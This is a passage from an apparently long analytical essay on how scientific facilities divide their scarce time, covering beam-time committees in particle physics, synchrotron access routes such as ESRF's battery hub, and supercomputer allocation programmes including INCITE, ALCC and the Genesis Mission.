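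The charm discovery of November 1974 is an even stronger example. At SLAC, Burton Richter's team was colliding electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, and counting the particles produced at different energies. Some counts near 3.1 billion electronvolts were several times higher than expected. Richter at first dismissed them as background and wanted to move on to higher energies, but colleagues persuaded him to spend a weekend checking. They found a sharp peak produced by a new particle. At Brookhaven, Samuel Ting's team had already found the same particle by firing protons at a beryllium target and measuring pairs of electrons and positrons. Such different methods were unlikely to produce the same error, and an Italian laboratory soon confirmed the result.

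The particle consisted of a charm quark and its antiquark, and it lived thousands of times longer than physicists expected for something so heavy. The discovery led to so much new work that physicists called the period the November Revolution (Bjorken, 1985, *The November Revolution*).

The philosopher Allan Franklin disputes Pickering's reading of another episode. A new theory of the weak force predicted that atoms would show a slight difference between left and right. In the late 1970s, experimenters at Oxford and the University of Washington did not find it, but a SLAC experiment with electrons found a related effect that the theory also predicted. Pickering asked why theorists did not look for a version of the theory that fitted all the results. Franklin replied that the atomic measurements were uncertain and that teams in Berkeley and Novosibirsk had contradicted them, so theorists had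 little reason to look for one. Pickering objects that critics such as Franklin and Galison attack a position he does not hold and that their idea of scientific reason is too simple.

The surprises of 1973 and 1974 make it very hard to attribute the change mainly to fashion. They explain why physicists came to believe in quarks, but not how much beam time research on quarks should have received. A committee could have accepted charm completely and still reserved half its beamlines for soft collisions, which remained common and poorly understood. Pickering's argument is more convincing about how committees chose to divide beam time. The surviving proposals and minutes can show what committees knew when they approved an experiment and whether they rejected good work on the old subjects, but not whether physicists who had pursued those subjects would have built an equally successful theory without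 quarks.

### Ting's three applications

In Physics Today's *Recollections of the November Revolution* (2024), Ting says that CERN and Fermilab both rejected his experiment. He recalls that most theorists thought it was useless and most experimenters thought it was too difficult. Physicists knew of three particles that resembled heavy versions of the photon, all with similar masses, and at Brookhaven he asked why there shouldn't be heavier ones. He did not present the experiment there as a search for new quarks.

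Wu (2024), a member of the team, recalls travelling to Brookhaven to present the proposal on 12 May 1972. She says that the laboratory accepted it quickly, after others had rejected "similar proposals", so CERN and Fermilab may not have considered exactly the same experiment. Both accounts were given long afterwards by members of the successful team, and neither includes the committees' own reasons. In both accounts, though, the experiment that later earned Ting a share of the Nobel Prize needed more than one place to apply.

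If each of n committees has an independent chance p of accepting a proposal, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An unusual but excellent proposal with a 30% chance at each of three laboratories has a 66% chance overall. A poor one with a 5% chance at each has a 14% chance, so extra committees also let through more bad experiments. The benefit shrinks when committees share opinions. If most theorists everywhere thought Ting's experiment was useless, a third committee would have raised its chance of acceptance by less than the formula suggests.

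The J/psi particle would have been discovered in 1974 even if Brookhaven had refused Ting's experiment, because Richter's team found it independently. Physics would have lost the immediate confirmation by a second method. Laboratory committees aren't the only ones who can block important work, since Richter himself nearly prevented his own team from making the crucial measurement.

A few years later, Ting proposed an experiment for CERN's proton–antiproton collider. The experiments committee chose a rival, UA2, after what Genuth and colleagues call a "shoot-out" in December 1978, even though Ting now had a Nobel Prize and, apparently, the support of CERN's research director-general. The committee may well have been right, since UA2 later helped discover the W and Z particles. But no other laboratory had a collider of this kind, so this time Ting couldn't take his proposal elsewhere.

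### Ranking projects for a whole country

The next accelerators were so expensive that even fewer laboratories could build them. In 1986 the SLAC physicist Martin Perl described the mood at a major conference as "waiting", because much of the field depended on results from four new machines. American physicists later began ranking large projects nationally through the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), which consults the field, compares projects under several possible budgets and advises the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

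A national ranking can prevent laboratories from starting more projects than the country can afford, but a good project that P5 ranks low has few other sources of funding. A high ranking doesn't guarantee funding either. P5 endorsed Fermilab's BTeV experiment in 2003, but the government cancelled it in early 2005.

In December 2023 P5 ranked CMB-S4 first among major new projects. It would have used telescopes in Chile and at the South Pole to study the oldest light in the universe. In May 2025 the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation said they could no longer support it. That autumn the Department of Energy replaced the advisory committee P5 had reported to, and five others, with a single committee for all the sciences it funds. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration had proposed for the National Science Foundation, but this did not require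 the agency to follow P5's ranking.

DUNE, a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab, fared better. An earlier P5 had made DUNE's predecessor a top priority in 2014, and by 2025 workers had dug the caverns for DUNE's detectors a mile underground in South Dakota. CMB-S4 ranked higher among new projects, but nobody had started building it.

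## Standing access and purpose-built stations at synchrotrons

A large particle physics experiment can take over an experimental hall, but a synchrotron serves dozens of stations at once. ESRF had 46 of these stations, called beamlines, in 2021 (McCarthy, *Report on new access models*, 2021). The people who run a synchrotron influence its research first by designing the stations, which limits what they can measure, and later by deciding who gets shifts on them. ESRF has ten stations for structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, which probably contributes to that subject's success in winning shifts there.

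Users can sometimes work around a station's design. When Stanford's synchrotron programme began in 1973, none of its first five instruments was meant for protein crystals. Hodgson (2026), in *Synchrotron structural biology at SSRL, the beginning and beyond*, recalls that his group squeezed a camera into a station that a Caltech team had built for other biological work, with that team's agreement. His group collected data there about 60 times faster than with a laboratory X-ray tube.

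Other stations were built for a particular kind of research. *BioCARS* describes a group of stations at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has been the stations' main funder since 1992. Keith Moffat led the stations for 26 years and focused them on recording proteins as they move.

### Routes to beam time

Most outside researchers submit single proposals. ESRF's panels grade these from 0 to 5.5, and its *Proposal review* says the balance between the countries funding the ring also counts. Awards usually come in multiples of three eight-hour shifts. At the Advanced Photon Source, likely impact counts for 45% of the reviewers' score, the quality of the research plan for 35% and the need to use the facility for 20% (Vanni 2025, *Comprehensive APS Beam Time Access Policy*). Single proposals suit experiments that a panel can judge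 separately and a team can finish in one visit.

Under block allocation, independent laboratories apply together for regular time and decide among themselves what to measure. This suits established groups with a steady supply of samples. Structural biologists at ESRF have used block allocation groups for about 20 years. Researchers there with one or a few projects can apply separately at any time.

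Synchrotrons give partners guaranteed time or priority in return for money or equipment. At the Advanced Light Source in California, some research teams help to fund, build or operate beamlines. Companies and academic groups can also buy time on three of its protein stations. BCSB, the Berkeley centre that runs these stations, gives such members priority over general users and lets them ask to go first in the queue for cancelled time (*How to Get Beamtime*). At the Advanced Photon Source, members of the teams that run some stations can use their own time without peer review. Partners can therefore pursue a subject for years even if a general committee would not rank it highly.

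Companies can also pay for time and keep their results confidential. Some send samples for the synchrotron's staff to measure. Drug companies made a larger commitment in 1992, according to *The evolving role of structural biology in pharma*, when they formed a consortium that now directs a beamline at the Advanced Photon Source. Paid access favours questions whose answers are worth money, particularly if the company needs them quickly.

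At ESRF, the share of time open to one-off proposals can depend heavily on a station's access arrangements. Its partner-run structural biology stations currently offer 33% of their time for public proposals. On other stations, ESRF normally limits long-term commitments, including block allocations, to 30% of a beamline's time, though management can make exceptions, according to ESRF's *HUB Proposals*. One-off proposals may therefore compete for at least 70% of the time on those stations when the limit applies.

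### Health funders and protein crystals

To find a protein's structure, crystallographers grow a crystal of it, pass X-rays through it and calculate the atoms' positions from the pattern of scattered rays. They deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy supported four of the five US synchrotrons where crystallographers could do this work, but many users had NIH grants. NIH had funded structural biology centres at Stanford's synchrotron from 1980 and at Cornell's from 1984.

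The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Synchrotron Radiation for Macromolecular Crystallography Report* (1999) lists at least $10 million in planned NIH support for protein crystallography stations in 1999. That was about 6% of the $163.4 million that the Department of Energy had budgeted for its four synchrotrons in 1997. Health funders could get stations designed for their subject at this price because the Department of Energy was already paying for the rings.

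They reserved the stations for biology mainly through their design. At Cornell, all the time on the three NIH-supported crystallography stations was open to general users. At Brookhaven, some partners also kept time for themselves. On one station, whose supporters included NIH researchers and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, general users got only 25% of the time. Across Brookhaven's nine working crystallography stations, they averaged 64%.

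Two NIH institutes later set up GM/CA, a group of crystallography stations at the Advanced Photon Source. According to NIH's *GM/CA@APS*, 157 research groups used them between 2016 and 2018. Each year these groups tested 35,000 samples and deposited 225 structures, or about one structure for every 156 samples. They tested most of the samples to find or improve a usable crystal, so the time needed to produce a structure depends heavily on how quickly users can test a sample.

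### Robots and shared shifts

Stanford's staff built a robot for this purpose, partly because Roger Kornberg's team needed to screen many crystals of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Kornberg won a Nobel Prize in 2006 for his work on the enzyme. The staff installed the first robot in June 2001. It took about 80 seconds to mount a crystal and 50 seconds to remove it, so it could handle about 220 crystals in a shift, not counting the time for X-ray measurements. From 2005, users could run the stations from their own laboratories. About three quarters of Stanford's crystallography groups did so by 2007, and more than 95% do now.

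Block allocation saves time differently, by letting a group of projects share a session. The group can fill the session with whatever is ready and needs only one set-up. *Structural Biology in Marseille*, a proposal from a group of French laboratories, covered 107 projects and requested 12 shifts at ESRF for the next allocation period, or less than an hour per project. If each project had won three shifts separately, the total would have been 321 shifts. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because many of the projects would not have had a crystal ready.

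The method also works outside biology. In 2021 ESRF gave time to a block allocation group studying historical materials, including the paint in deteriorating pictures. McCarthy reports that 21 researchers or groups measured more than 250 samples in 19 shifts. ESRF's research director, quoted by ESRFnews (2021), estimated that two earlier test runs had produced data on 139 samples in the time that might previously have allowed two experiments. These savings are in beam time only and don't account for the cost of growing crystals or paying the staff who maintain the robots.

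### Access, equipment or demand

The Office of Science and Technology Policy reported that synchrotrons accounted for 18% of new protein crystal structures in 1990 and 44% in 1996. *Protein Data Bank depositions from synchrotron sources* (Jiang and Sweet, 2004) found a share of more than half every year from 1999 and 75% by 2003. According to Hodgson, the share has been above 90% since 2016. He also gives a figure of about 1% for 1994, which can't be reconciled with the 18% for 1990. The higher figure is more believable because early Protein Data Bank entries often left the field for the X-ray source blank, as *Synchrotron radiation as a tool for macromolecular X-Ray Crystallography* (Grabowski, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains.

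Demand from biologists was also rising quickly. Crystallographers deposited 512 structures in 1991 and 1,437 in 1996. If the synchrotron share in 1991 was still 18%, structures from synchrotrons rose from about 92 to 632, and those from laboratory X-ray sources rose from about 420 to 805. Better synchrotron access can't explain all the growth, because laboratory structures nearly doubled, and general demand alone can't explain why synchrotron structures increased almost sevenfold.

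Users did not always fill spare time immediately. They requested 58% of one Stanford crystallography station's capacity in 1996, 95% in 1997 and 115% in 1998. Across the country, capacity roughly doubled after 1991, but demand was still about twice the supply in 1997. Building stations may have encouraged more biologists to apply, but biologists were also finding more proteins to study.

Access is harder to separate from equipment. Electronic detectors replaced film, crystallographers learned to freeze crystals to limit X-ray damage, and software automated much of the work. Some of these advances also helped people using laboratory sources, so they don't fully explain why crystallographers moved to synchrotrons. But NIH-funded centres developed or installed many of them at their stations, so a biologist who won time there got a detector, a robot and expert help along with the X-rays.

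The synchrotron beam itself made some extra research possible. Crystals of a copper protein from cucumbers had existed for more than ten years, but no one could work out the protein's structure until Hodgson's team took measurements at four X-ray wavelengths over about eight days. Ordinary laboratory sources produce only fixed wavelengths, so more time on a laboratory source would not have helped. For an easier protein, a synchrotron may only have replaced a slower measurement in an ordinary laboratory. That would raise the share of structures solved at synchrotrons without increasing the total number solved.

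More recent figures suggest that access alone is not enough to keep a field growing. *Status of macromolecular crystallography beamlines at SSRF* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 130 protein crystallography beamlines operate worldwide. Yet Grabowski and colleagues found that the yearly number of X-ray structures had levelled off since 2017. They attribute this partly to the end of funding for most structural genomics programmes, which determined structures in bulk, and partly to cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules without crystals. The Protein Data Bank released 57 structures from electron microscopy in 2010 and 412 in 2016, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*.

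By 2020, the structural genomics programmes had contributed more than 11,300 synchrotron structures, slightly under a tenth of the total. Most of the work therefore came from scientists with other funding and their own reasons to use the beam. Health funders seem to have made a growing field much more productive, but they probably could not have created one of this size with stations alone.

### ESRF's battery hub

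In 2021 ESRF tried standing access for battery research, which needs many kinds of station. A battery's performance depends on chemical reactions, changes in crystal structure and cracks, at scales from atoms to the whole device, and different stations measure each of these. Researchers previously submitted separate proposals to several panels, and if one panel refused, the whole study could fail. Three years of guaranteed time removes that risk, as Cartwright (2023) explains in ESRF's magazine.

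The risk grows quickly with the number of stations a study needs. If it needs six and each panel has an independent 60% chance of approving its part, the chance that all six approve is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The odds would be better if the panels tended to favor the same proposals, but a sensible team might still propose six smaller experiments instead, each able to produce a paper on its own.

Single awards also make it hard to plan repeated measurements. Most researchers used to apply to ESRF for a single six-month period. ESRFnews (2023) points out that a block allocation group can arrange measurements over months or years to follow slow changes. A group that knows it will return can also spend one visit developing a method and the next using it, while a group with a single award has a strong reason to choose a method that already works.

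The French research organisation CEA led the battery pilot, called a hub, from 2021 to 2024. The pilot received 79 shifts on 12 beamlines in its first half-year and planned to use 19 beamlines over three years. Under ESRF's later, tighter rules, a hub normally gets up to 18 shifts per half-year on each of up to six beamlines, or at most 648 shifts over three years. It must include at least three independent research groups, which must share data and knowledge before publication. Members can't submit separate proposals for work that the hub could do on the same beamlines.

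An expert panel judges the proposal's science and its value to society, and the regular panels consider its effect on other users. ESRF's scientific advisory committee then makes a recommendation to management. The hub must submit a detailed request every six months and show every year that it achieves more than separate proposals would. ESRF can end the arrangement if the results are poor or competing proposals are better.

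McCarthy described a facility's new role as "driver/facilitator" for chosen subjects, and ESRF solicited the pilot proposals. Under its current rules, however, ESRF doesn't issue calls for hubs on particular topics. It expects researchers to suggest them, although they must first discuss the idea with management. Applicants therefore have some choice of subject, but only within fields that ESRF considers important to society.

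There is little evidence that the battery hub worked. ESRF lists ten refereed papers from the pilot, published between 2022 and 2024. One showed how X-ray damage can distort battery experiments, which is the sort of groundwork that repeat access should make easier. But ESRF was very active in battery research before the pilot, and the same teams might have published similar papers using ordinary awards. *Building a community lightsource meta-infrastructure to accelerate battery innovation in Europe* (Lyonnard, Biscari and colleagues, 2025) argues that hubs speed up complex studies and lead to better choices of experiment. However, Lyonnard coordinated the hub, and the paper does not compare its output with that of similar teams without guaranteed time.

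Other facilities have copied the idea anyway. MAX IV is running a two-year pilot, and its *Hub Access* describes the evaluation method as "work in progress". At ESRF, the successor is the European Battery Hub, which has seven partners and six core beamlines.

### Less room for newcomers

Standing access, like a fixed share of telescope time, leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a station has 100 shifts and applicants with one-off proposals request 160. If long-term commitments take the full 30% that ESRF normally allows, these applicants get 70 shifts, or 44% of what they requested. At a partner-run station that offers 33 shifts to the public, they get 21%. But if the station would not exist without the partner's money, those 33 shifts are a gain for outsiders.

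Newcomers to battery research can still submit ordinary proposals to ESRF or try to join the hub. The pilot admitted new partners only after it had finished, and its successor planned to take applications from September 2025, after a year of operation. The hub's board decides who may join, so established groups choose which newcomers share their time. ESRF's reviewers monitor these decisions, and the hub must report the reasons for each.

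A purpose-built station can also make it easier for newcomers to start work in its subject. Hodgson credits robots, remote access and training with attracting biologists who were not experts in crystallography. They needed less experience to use a Stanford protein station than their predecessors did in the 1970s, but a newcomer with a metal sample still needed a different station.

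## Mission shares and technical entry rules at supercomputing centres

Unlike a purpose-built synchrotron station, a single supercomputer can simulate a protein, a star or a jet engine, so its managers could change the mix of subjects every year without building anything. In the United States, they divide the time between programmes with different purposes and seldom give each subject a share. They also ask applicants to show that their software can use a very large machine, which is much easier in some fields than in others.

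### The National Science Foundation's centres

In the early 1980s, most American supercomputers were in government laboratories, and few university scientists could use one. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, travelled to Munich to run his calculations on an American-built machine. In 1982, a panel led by the mathematician Peter Lax warned that the shortage was holding back research. The National Science Foundation responded in 1985 and 1986 by founding centres at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego for university scientists in any field.

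The National Science Foundation did not give each field a quota. Physicists, chemists and astronomers who already relied on large calculations were well placed to use the new machines because they had software ready to run. Later rules also tied computing time to grants. Under XSEDE, which allocated time on the foundation's machines from 2011 to 2022, applicants with a peer-reviewed grant did not have to defend their science again. The allocation committee mainly checked their methods and whether they had asked for a reasonable amount of time. A field that won more grants could therefore expect more computing time, even though the grant panels were not trying to allocate it.

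Simakov, White and colleagues (2018) examined the National Science Foundation's job records from 2011 to 2017 in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*. The heaviest users were researchers in the physical sciences and biology. Many of the biologists ran molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how every atom in a protein and the surrounding water moves.

Records like these can hide the growth of machine learning, because a biologist who trains a neural network still counts as a biologist. Project descriptions show more of it. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility highlighted ten of the 75 projects that won time for 2026 through INCITE, the Energy Department's open competition. Five involve AI, including one that designs proteins from written prompts and another that uses machine learning to study extreme weather. The facility may have picked AI projects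 for publicity, so half is probably too high for the whole programme. But almost all of these projects belong to older fields such as biology, climate science and fusion, where machine learning has spread as a method without necessarily changing each field's share.

### Three routes to the Energy Department's machines

The Department of Energy divides the time on its two largest open machines, Frontier and Aurora, among three programmes:

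| Programme | Share of time | Who decides | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers of the two computing centres, after peer review | High-impact work in any field that needs the largest machines |
| ALCC | 10–30% | The department's programme managers, after peer review | The department's missions, national emergencies and new users |
| Director's discretion | 10% | The director of each centre | Preparation for larger projects and the centre's own priorities |

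Panels from different disciplines rate INCITE proposals, and the awards committee starts from the top of their rankings. INCITE reserves no computing time for particular subjects. Scientists from any country can apply, regardless of who funds them. One of the larger awards for 2026 gave a team a million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei (INCITE, 2026).

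Competition for INCITE awards has become harder. In the 2024 round, 108 proposals led to 75 awards, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. The 2026 round had about a third more proposals and again made 75 awards. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) reports that reviewers considered 88% of the 2026 proposals meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals received no award. A committee that wanted to favour a subject would have had plenty of acceptable proposals to choose from.

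For 2026, INCITE approved 19 of 20 renewals for existing projects but only 56 of 122 new proposals. An award can cover up to three years, and a renewal is mainly a check that the team has met its milestones. This protects long projects from a bad round but somewhat disadvantages newcomers. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* do, however, require a team to compete again from the beginning once its approved term ends.

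INCITE reserves 10% of its hours for one group of people, researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project before. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* explains that reviewers grade these proposals like any others, and managers then consider the good ones separately. For 2026, these researchers accounted for 23% of the time requested on Frontier and 19% of the time INCITE awarded there. On Aurora, they accounted for 18% of the time requested and 13% of the time awarded. Both awarded shares were above the 10% reservation but below the group's share of requests. The reservation may have helped individual projects get time, but 10% was too low to matter as a minimum for the whole group that year.

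The department directs computing time more openly through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* asks for high-risk, high-payoff projects in areas "directly related to the DOE mission", as well as projects that respond to national emergencies or bring in new users. Programme managers from across the department make the final selection. For the year from July 2026, the department expected to have 20 million node-hours available on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. The previous year it awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, according to the Department of Energy (2025), an average of about 680,000 each, which is not far below a typical INCITE award. The department can therefore devote a large amount of computing to its own priorities while leaving INCITE open to every subject.

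The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts demand for this time at five times the supply for ALCC in 2025–26 and three times for INCITE in 2025. A scientist whose subject matches the department's mission can apply to both programmes, but the odds are not necessarily better in ALCC, the mission programme.

The department comes closer to fixed subject shares at NERSC, its computing centre in Berkeley, where each Office of Science programme, such as fusion or nuclear physics, has its own pool of hours. According to NERSC's *ERCAP 2026*, applicants choose a programme, which evaluates the proposal and supplies the hours. A fusion researcher therefore competes with other fusion researchers, much as a Hubble applicant competes within a panel.

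### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Trump's order directed the energy secretary to identify computing that the government already had or could get through industry partners. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes the order as a redirection of existing investments. But the department is also adding machines through partnerships. Its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists one with the chipmaker AMD and two with NVIDIA and Oracle.

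So far the mission has influenced research mainly through money. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories. In February 2026 the department published 26 scientific and technical challenges, and in March it invited applications on some of them. By October it had chosen 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 large ones that will share $159 million. One team will build a computer model of a fusion device, and another will collect RNA structures for training AI.

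Most projects are much smaller. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a first-phase team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and must measure whether AI improves its research. After six months, officials decide whether the team may apply for a three-year award, which they expect to give to only a small fraction of teams. This discourages the crudest relabelling, where a team adds "AI" to the title of an existing project and carries on for years. But a team that was going to use AI anyway could pass the test easily, and the department couldn't tell that its funding had made no difference.

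A Genesis award does not automatically include supercomputer time. A machine-written summary of a Department of Energy webinar, MIT's *DOE Genesis Webinar AI Summary* (2026), says any allocation would come through a separate process and applicants should bring their own computing if they can. In April 2026 the department added "availability of computational resources" to the factors it could weigh when choosing projects, so teams that already have access to a large machine may have an advantage in selection. In July the department promised about 278 teams access to a new platform that includes high-performance computing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

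If each of those teams wanted 50,000 node-hours on Frontier, together they would need about 14 million. Judging from INCITE's awards for 2026, the director's 10% of Frontier comes to roughly 6 million. The rest would have to come from newer machines or from the competitions that everyone else uses.

The formal division of time on Frontier and Aurora has not changed. INCITE is still offering up to 60% of it for 2027, and the department promises in its budget request to keep allocating both machines competitively. But the budget would change which researchers have money to prepare proposals. It would cut applied mathematics research by 22% and computer science research by 41%, and raise spending on partnerships with other sciences by 38%, partly to support the Genesis mission. The losses are smaller than they look, because some of the cut work would move to a department-wide AI programme. Darío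 Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even without any diversion, several hundred newly funded teams will lengthen the queue for computing time and shift its mix of subjects toward the mission's challenges.

### How rules about scale favour some fields

INCITE's rules on project size can favour a subject without naming it. For 2027 it expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine. It warns about requests below a fifth of the average award, which was 827,000 node-hours on Frontier in 2026, so the warning would apply there below about 165,000 node-hours. That is enough to run 100 nodes for 69 days. Each Frontier node has four GPUs, so a team would need to request at least about 660,000 GPU-hours to avoid the warning.

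Applicants must also show that their software runs efficiently on many nodes at once. The usual test is to give the same problem to more and more nodes and measure how much faster it finishes. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among *n* nodes, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1% of a program's work is sequential, it runs only 91 times faster on 1,000 nodes than on one, so about nine tenths of the computing power is wasted. If 0.01% is sequential, it runs 909 times faster and wastes about a tenth. A small difference in the structure of a problem can therefore decide whether a team's proposal is credible.

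Problems that spread over a large space often divide well. An engineer simulating airflow through a turbine can divide the air into thousands of blocks and give one to each processor, which needs to exchange information only with its neighbours. With a bigger machine, the engineer can use more blocks and see finer detail. INCITE also accepts scaling evidence in which the problem grows with the number of nodes.

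A simulation of a small protein is much harder to divide. If a biologist spreads 100,000 atoms over 4,000 GPUs, each GPU has only 25 atoms to work on and spends most of its time waiting for the others. The biologist could simulate a larger protein, but often needs to know how the small one behaves over a longer time. Each step of the simulation depends on the one before, so extra nodes can't work on later steps in advance.

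Researchers can get round this by running many separate simulations. INCITE may accept such a collection if the team needs the results quickly and has software to manage all the runs. It will probably refuse if a smaller computer could finish the work in a reasonable time, or if the collection consists of millions of small independent jobs. This is a sensible way to use a rare machine, and it does little harm to researchers who have a good smaller computer. For those who don't, their subject can get less computing even though no reviewer judged it less worthwhile.

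The rules also favour experienced teams in every field. Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to test their software on the machine before they apply, at the size they plan to run, and list "waiting to hire a postdoc" as a sign that a team isn't ready. Newcomers can request a few thousand node-hours of the director's discretionary time for testing, and INCITE recommends doing so at least two months before the call closes. Teams therefore often start with discretionary time before they enter the open competition.

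ALCC projects face a further deadline after they win an allocation, and teams that start slowly can lose some of their hours. Under the Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that began in July 2026 with a million node-hours and had used only 80,000 by 1 November would lose a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000, unless it obtained an exemption. The department can give that time to teams that are ready to use it. But the teams most likely to lose hours are those still adapting their software, and ALCC is supposed to bring in new users.

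Oak Ridge has tried to help such teams before its next machine, Discovery, arrives. OLCF's *Call for Proposals Open to Develop Discovery Supercomputer's First Science Applications* (2026) invited groups with different levels of experience, including some that had not made full use of Frontier's GPUs. Help with software may give a new field better access to a machine than a reserved share would, because researchers can't use reserved hours if their programs don't run.

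### Anton, a machine for one kind of problem

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed a different kind of computer to address the difficulty with small proteins. A molecular dynamics simulation usually advances about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, so simulating a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) takes about 500 billion steps, completed one after another. The laboratory's machine, Anton, had 512 custom chips that did little except calculate the forces between atoms and pass the results to one another very quickly. In 2010 its designers reported simulating a small protein for a millisecond, more than 100 times longer than any previously published simulation.

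That year the laboratory lent an Anton to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, free of charge, for non-commercial research. The US National Institutes of Health paid to run it. Anton's 512 nodes could supply at most about 4.5 million node-hours a year. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee of specialists to evaluate proposals in regular rounds. Applicants had to show that their question was important and that they needed Anton's speed to answer it. The laboratory had already settled the subject by designing Anton to run only molecular simulations, so climate scientists, for example, could not have used it. The committee could therefore concentrate on comparing one molecular simulation with another.

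Benoît Roux and Eduardo Perozo's groups at the University of Chicago used the Pittsburgh machine to study a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium cross a cell's membrane. After such a channel opens, it can stop conducting and then take several seconds to recover. In 2013 the groups reported that water molecules trapped behind the channel's narrowest part hold it in the non-conducting state. They could watch the channel recover only because the simulation ran long enough.

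This is better evidence of additional research than most facilities can offer. University scientists had no other computer that could produce a single simulation of that length, so Anton did more than save them money on cloud computing. They could also study slow changes by combining thousands of short simulations, as some groups were already doing with volunteers' home computers, and some of Anton's users would presumably have tried that instead. The machine also helped a field that already had trained people, established software and many unanswered questions. Pittsburgh replaced it with a faster Anton 2 in 2016, and biologists kept applying.

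### Emergency priority during the pandemic

In March 2020 the White House, IBM, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation took about a week to set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. It let researchers apply once for time on machines belonging to government laboratories, universities and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Volunteer experts judged short proposals within days, and others matched successful ones to suitable machines. By comparison, teams that applied to INCITE by 15 June 2026 will start work in February 2027. The consortium grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, including work on possible drugs, the structure of the virus and the spread of infection.

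Centres also used their directors' discretionary time. Rommie Amaro's group at the University of California, San Diego, received some on Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, and simulated the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells. The group found that two sugar chains on the spike help hold it in the position where it can attach to a cell. When the researchers altered the protein in the laboratory to lack those sugars, it attached less well.

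Amaro's group had already simulated the influenza virus, so it had the software and skills to switch to the new virus within weeks. Amaro also leads the 2026 INCITE project on HIV's envelope protein. Emergency priority seems to have worked best for groups like Amaro's, which could apply an existing method. It would have been much less useful to a field that still had to train its researchers.

The practical results are harder to assess. Teams at several centres screened large collections of chemicals by computer and published lists of possible drugs, but most compounds on such lists fail in later tests. The first drug shown to reduce deaths, dexamethasone, was an old steroid that doctors tested in a clinical trial. The number of projects therefore indicates how quickly the consortium could redirect computing, but it is a poor measure of how many patients benefited.

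Synchrotrons also opened fast-track calls, some while they were closed to most other users. Scientists at Diamond and their collaborators tested more than 1,250 small chemical fragments against one of the virus's main enzymes and found 74 that attached to it, which gave drug designers a starting point.

A list of the computing projects that ran can't show what work they displaced. Companies supplied some of the hours, and some jobs on public machines may only have run a few weeks later than planned. If the response to a similar emergency took half of the director's time on Frontier today, it would use about 3 million node-hours without reducing any INCITE award. Established projects would continue, and much of the loss would fall on newcomers who needed that time to test their software before they could apply.

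## Whether access changes what scientists study

A computing centre's records show which projects ran, but not what the scientists would have done without the computing time. Most evidence from other facilities has the same gap. Hubble's flagged ultraviolet proposals accounted for a slightly larger share of the orbits awarded than of the orbits requested, and Pickering's history describes beam time and theory changing together, but neither case includes a comparison group of similar scientists without access. Some researchers have found such groups by studying scientists who gained or lost access for reasons that had little to do with their research plans.

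### Facility effects and committee effects

A facility effect is the difference a facility makes by existing or by having more capacity. A committee effect is the difference a committee makes by choosing which applicants get the available time.

Suppose a new beamline offers 300 shifts a year, and its committee gives 200 to chemists and 100 to biologists. The facility effect is what both groups gain compared with having no beamline. The committee effect is the difference from an even split, which is 50 more shifts for the chemists and 50 fewer for the biologists. The beamline could transform both subjects even if the committee's choice made almost no difference, for instance because either group could easily get another 50 shifts abroad.

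A director who reserves time for a subject is making the same kind of choice as the committee, because that time would otherwise go to other applicants. Most research that tries to isolate causes is about facilities.

### Supercomputer time and research topics

*AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) reports that a growing share of high-impact, highly novel research uses AI and supercomputing together. Access to computing may make research more novel, or scientists with novel ideas may be better at winning computing time. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, tried to separate the two explanations using XSEDE's allocation of time on the National Science Foundation's supercomputers.

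Each quarter, XSEDE's committee of about 60 computational scientists recommended how much computing each project needed. They reviewed requests without knowing how much was available. The recommendations usually added up to more than the machines could supply, so staff cut them with a formula:

award = (1 − G) × (Rₙ + F × Rₒ) × size factor

Rₙ is the part of the recommendation that National Science Foundation grants supported, and Rₒ is the rest. F gives Rₒ a lower priority, and the size factor protects small awards. Staff set G, the general cut, so that the awards fit the supply.

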